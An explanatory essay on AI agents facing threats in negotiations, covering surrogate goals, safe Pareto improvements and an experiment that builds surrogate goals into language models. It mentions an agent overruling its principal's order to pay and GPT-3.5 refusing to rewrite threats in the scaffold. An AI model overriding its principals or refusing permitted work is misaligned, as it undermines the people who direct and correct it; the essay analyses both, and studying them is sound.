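The agent must also know who is speaking. In Liu's benchmark, it consults its principal through a channel the other side can't see, and under the strict prompt, a claim to be the manager carries no authority if it is made in the negotiation itself. This protects Bob from impostors, but the agent would also ignore his real manager if she wrote there. Accepting an order to stop from almost anyone would be risky, even though stopping usually does less damage than paying, because a threatener may want the agent to stop, as Alice does when she tries to drive Bob out of the market.

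Agents also miss corrections for more ordinary reasons. In 30% of Liu's scenarios, the principal set a tighter limit partway through the negotiation. Of the agreements that followed, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. This looks more like inattention than defiance, and enforcing the new limit in code would prevent such agreements.

The conflict is hardest to avoid when Alice frightens Bob into ordering his agent to pay. If the agent obeys, the threat succeeds, but if it refuses, it overrules its own principal because it thinks it knows better, which could be far more dangerous in other situations. Bob can avoid giving it that choice by arranging in advance for his bank to delay unusual payments by 24 hours or require a second person's signature. The agent can then follow his order immediately, but the money won't move until he has had time to reconsider or a colleague has agreed.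 The same delay would apply in a real emergency, so Bob has to decide beforehand how long he could safely wait.

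## Can threats be made harmless instead of being refused?

Limits and delays can stop Alice from getting paid, but Bob still suffers if she carries out her threat. A surrogate goal is meant to prevent that harm. Bob gives his agent an additional goal so that Alice will threaten something he doesn't mind losing.

In the advertising case, suppose Bob has made his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on hostile advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the local market. This threat is as likely to succeed as the original one and costs her the same to carry out. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's reputation is unharmed.

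According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) describes an agent who fears death threats and makes herself care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the new goal doesn't distract her from her other goals. She could also care about the sphere only when somebody makes one to carry out a threat, but then she has to recognise threats. Baumann also mentions a bolder version, which he considers particularly brittle, in which carrying out the threat would do some good. For instance, an agent might dread the threatener giving $100 to a hospital.

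How much Bob saves depends on how often his agent gives in. In the running example, the demand is 100, the threatened harm is 300, and carrying out the threat costs 25. The equivalent surrogate threat is to burn 25.

| How often the agent gives in | Alice's average profit, either threat | Bob's average loss, ordinary threat | Bob's average loss, surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | +100 | 100 | 100 |
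| Half the time | +37.5 | 200 | 50 |
| One time in four | +6.25 | 250 | 25 |

Bob saves nothing if his agent always gives in, because Alice never has to carry out a threat. He saves most if the agent refuses often but not often enough to deter her. Lowering the concession rate from 90% to 30% doubles his loss from ordinary threats but reduces his loss to surrogate threats from 90 to 30.

### Safe Pareto improvements

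A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) asked whether people who delegate a negotiation (the principals) can guarantee such an improvement without predicting how their representatives will negotiate. The principals may agree to restrict the options their representatives consider, or tell them to value outcomes differently than the principals do. The improvement is safe if every principal ends up at least as well off as they would have been without the change, however the representatives would have played.

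*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They don't need to agree on a fair division, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

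But making conflict less harmful can change how people bargain. If crashing were harmless in the game of Chicken, both drivers would keep going. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid this in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* by keeping the incentives the same while raising the payoffs. In their version of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both keep going and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, but the second player would never choose this.

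The players agree to a new game in which every payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. If both keep going, each now gets −2, and if both swerve, each gets 4. If only one swerves, that player gets 3 and the other still gets 5. They produce most of these results by having the second player concede and then sharing the 8 units. If both choose to keep going, they use a lottery in which they still crash five times in 12. The strategic choice is the same for both players, so they should choose as they would have before, and neither can end up worse off.

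A surrogate goal is simpler because only one outcome changes. When Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she still loses 25, but Bob loses nothing instead of 300. As long as neither side bargains differently, Bob is better off and Alice is no worse off than before.

Safe improvements don't exist in every game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each of seven game sizes, and found that safe improvements were substantially more common when the players could burn money or pay each other. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, since each player could ask for a larger share of the gain. Random payoffs may not resemble the ones that real threateners face, so we can't infer from these results how often Bob could use a safe improvement.

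### When both sides would accept the change

Even if a change would benefit everyone, Alice may worry that accepting it will make Bob bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied this problem using programs that can read each other's code, as in program equilibrium.

In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses those values, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. The assistants could instead run programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both stuck to their original demands. If the demands clash and both programs propose the same better outcome, such as the third slot, they take it.

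Each principal is willing to use such a program if they are certain that the other side won't punish them for it. This means that a program that doesn't renegotiate with theirs will treat it as it would have treated their original program. Renegotiation could still fail if the two programs propose different improvements, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a set of outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. Under a similar assumption about punishment, each principal then gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome they like least. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each of them 1.

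The programs must be able to read each other exactly, and the principals must choose them independently. These conditions are hard to meet in a negotiation over email. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni lists both, along with the beliefs about punishment, as assumptions that need more work. He also says that the 2024 algorithm needs changing because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

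The guarantee could even encourage threats. In the running example, the efficient outcome Alice likes least is making no threat and getting zero. If she were guaranteed at least zero, she would no longer lose 25 when a threat was refused, so threatening would be profitable even if Bob's agent rarely gave in. A surrogate goal avoids this because she still has to burn the money.

But a surrogate goal gives Bob a reason to bargain harder. Once refusing no longer harms him, he may want his agent to give in to 30% of threats instead of 50%. Alice's average profit would then fall from 37.5 to 12.5, so she might ignore surrogate goals. One condition DiGiovanni considers is that an agent should make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the arrangement. Bob could try to meet this condition by giving the agent its surrogate goal first and then letting it decide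 how firm to be. The agent cares about the burned money, so it has less reason than Bob to be too firm.

### Building a surrogate goal into an LLM agent

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Every scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

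For each version, the researchers counted how often the model gave in across 20 responses. They wrote the instructions so that the models would give in to some threats and refuse others, because a model that refuses every threat already treats ordinary and surrogate threats alike. The instructions also discouraged giving in to pointless threats.

They compared four methods:

- **Prompt.** The model's instructions explain surrogate goals, tell it to adopt one, and give examples of ordinary threats, surrogate threats and messages that aren't threats.
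- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer a threat to burn money as it would answer the matching ordinary threat.
- **Three-step scaffold.** The model checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the matching ordinary threat. The model then responds to the rewritten message in a new conversation that contains no mention of surrogate goals.
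- **Scaffold with trained translation.** This works in the same way, but fine-tuning has prepared the model for the rewriting step.

The scaffold uses a new conversation because a model told that the threat is only to burn money may infer that its user is safe, and so refuse more often. If the detection and rewriting are accurate, the model makes its final decision without that information.

To score each method, the researchers compared how often the treated model gave in to surrogate threats with how often the untreated model gave in to ordinary ones. They squared the difference between the two rates for each scenario and averaged the results. If the rates were 40% and 50%, the squared difference would be 0.01. Squaring gives large mismatches more weight and keeps differences in opposite directions from canceling out across scenarios. The researchers corrected for the random variation in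 20 responses, so an estimate can fall slightly below zero when the match is very close.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the scaffold came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. This order was the same across the models. Fine-tuning and the scaffold also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the prompt altered them. Training a model on its own earlier answers worked better than training it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4, even though the model's own answers never mentioned burning money.

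A surrogate goal shouldn't affect the agent's other work. If Bob asks for advice about an art show where somebody burns banknotes, his agent shouldn't spend his money to stop the burning. The researchers tested for such side effects in 1,216 scenarios where a model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
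|---|---|
| Three-step scaffold | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | over 10% |

The scaffold had the smallest side effects because it leaves a message unchanged unless it detects a surrogate threat. The scaffold and fine-tuning had at most a very small effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but GPT-4's scores didn't fall.

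The scaffold worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite a message as an ordinary threat. Only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. This method can therefore fail when a model is reluctant to write threats for safety reasons, even if the threat is addressed to the model's own user.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes other work on safe Pareto improvements but doesn't mention a repeat of this experiment on newer models. Newer models might follow the simple prompt more accurately, or they might recognize that surrogate threats are harmless and so refuse them more firmly.

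The task was also easier than real bargaining. Each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent, and the model could only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, it isn't clear what the matching response to burned money would be. The experiment also included no threateners who could choose their target, so it doesn't show whether Alice would burn money instead of buying advertisements.

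### Would threateners choose the harmless target?

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes Bob's agent cares about it. If she thinks Bob is bluffing, she will threaten his reputation as before. Baumann points out that this is no worse than having no surrogate goal, as long as the agent responds to ordinary threats as it would without one.

His follow-up post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), explains why she is hard to convince. People usually judge what an agent values by watching what it does. If it often takes precautions to protect Bob's reputation, they can tell that it cares about his reputation. But a good surrogate goal has almost no effect on ordinary behaviour, so an outsider sees little evidence of it. The agent could prove that it cares about fires by spending some of Bob's money on preventing them, but that wastes the money. Baumann hopes that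 AI systems can avoid this trade-off by making their goals visible to everyone.

Private testing helps here because Alice can send both kinds of threat to a copy of the agent, but she needs many tests to confirm that it treats them equally. If the agent gives in about half the time and she tests each kind of threat 100 times, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. Narrowing it to five points takes nearly 800 tests of each kind. In the running example, a gap of five points changes her average profit by 6.25 per threat.

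She learns even less by watching the agent in use. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check by observing what happened, such as a promise not to take certain actions. A promise to give in to threats half the time is much harder to check this way, since a single refusal is consistent with it.

Alice also has reason to doubt the goal because Bob, who doesn't mind if she burns her money, would block the payment if he could. A rule that he must approve concessions, or a bank delay that lets him cancel them, undermines a surrogate goal. For the goal to be credible, he has to let the agent pay without his approval, which removes some of his protection against its other mistakes. Later training could also undermine the goal. If a developer rewards the agent according to Bob's actual profits, refusing a surrogate threat scores zero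 and giving in scores −100, so the agent learns to refuse.

Alice may also know something that makes ordinary threats more attractive to her. Suppose she has unsold advertising space, so the hostile campaign would cost her only 15. If the agent gives in to either threat half the time, she averages 42.5 by threatening the campaign and 37.5 by threatening to burn 25. Bob could make her prefer the surrogate threat by having the agent give in to it slightly more than 54% of the time. He could instead have the agent treat a threat to burn just under 15 as seriously as a campaign costing her 25, but surrogate threats would then become profitable once the agent gives in about 13% of the time, rather than 20%.

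*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener, Alice, who privately knows how much she would lose by carrying out each threat, including through damage to her reputation. Bob, whom she threatens, doesn't know this, so he can't simply calculate the right concession. Baumann sees a real trade-off for Bob, because a more attractive surrogate target deflects more threats but weakens his bargaining position.

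A surrogate goal may also attract people who wouldn't have made an ordinary threat. A company that would never spread rumours, because it could be sued, might be willing to burn some money. The problem is worse when the ordinary threat costs almost nothing to carry out. If Alice has Bob's customer records, publishing them costs her perhaps a cent. If Bob's agent took a threat to burn one cent as seriously as a threat to publish the records, anyone could exploit it, including people who had no records. The agent would first have to check that the sender could carry out the ordinary threat.

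The problem grows if many agents share a surrogate goal. Suppose Alice tells 1,000 agents that she will burn 25 unless every one of them pays her 100, and 5% of them pay. She collects 5,000 and burns 25 once. With separate ordinary threats, she would spend 25 on each of the 950 refusals, or 23,750 in total. Baumann suggests agents could use long random numbers to give themselves different surrogate goals. Bob's agent might care only about money that Alice destroys in a transaction marked with Bob's number. But if a single ordinary threat would harm several businesses at once, they may need a shared goal, because otherwise Alice could still prefer the ordinary threat.

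### Combining a surrogate goal with refusal

Even if Alice believes the surrogate goal is real and knows exactly how much it matters, she has no reason to threaten it instead of Bob when both threats earn her the same. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats than to surrogate ones. If it gives in to 50% of surrogate threats and 45% of ordinary ones, Alice averages 37.5 with the surrogate threat of burning money and 31.25 by threatening Bob.

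The table compares this policy with others in the running example. As before, 10% of would-be threateners are determined.

| Policy | Gives in to surrogate threats | Gives in to ordinary threats | Bob's average loss if threateners use surrogate threats | Bob's average loss if they use ordinary threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | – | 50% | – | 200 |
| Equal treatment | 50% | 50% | 50 | 200 |
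| Slightly firmer on ordinary threats | 50% | 45% | 50 | 210 |
| Firm on both | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 28 |
| Never gives in | 0% | 0% | – | 30 |

Losses are per would-be threatener. With the slightly firmer policy, Bob loses an extra 10 whenever Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal or ignores it. The policy is still better than having no surrogate goal if more than one threatener in 16 switches to targeting the surrogate goal.

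However, an agent that never gives in does better than this policy, losing only 30. With a surrogate goal, threats that are carried out no longer harm Bob, but making them is still rewarded, so everyone still threatens him and half of them get paid. If Bob always refuses, threateners gain nothing, but he suffers the full harm from anyone who carries out a threat anyway. With these payoffs, never giving in is better than the slightly firmer policy if fewer than one would-be threatener in six is determined. DiGiovanni discusses a related gap in the theory, which Oesterheld pointed out. A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than the default, but one party may have another option that it prefers.

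If the agent is firm on both kinds of threat, it gives in too rarely for opportunists to profit, and the determined threateners who remain do no harm if they choose to burn money. But some will choose the advertisements instead, either because they hate Bob and want to hurt him or because they committed to the advertisements before reading his policy and can't change target. If all the determined threateners do this, Bob loses 28, which is hardly better than never giving in.

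This policy also makes Alice worse off than an agent that gives in half the time, so it isn't a safe Pareto improvement on that agent. Baumann warns that threateners may punish targets for adopting policies that hurt the threateners, and that they would aim the punishment at something the targets actually value. He suggests introducing the surrogate goal before any firmer policy, in the hope that it will deflect the punishment too.

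The surrogate goal is most useful if Bob has misjudged how firm his agent needs to be. Suppose carrying out a threat costs Alice only 5, not 25. She then breaks even when the agent gives in about 5% of the time, so an agent that gives in to 15% of surrogate threats and 10% of ordinary ones no longer deters threateners like her. Bob loses an average of 280 per ordinary threat, but only 15 per surrogate threat to burn money.
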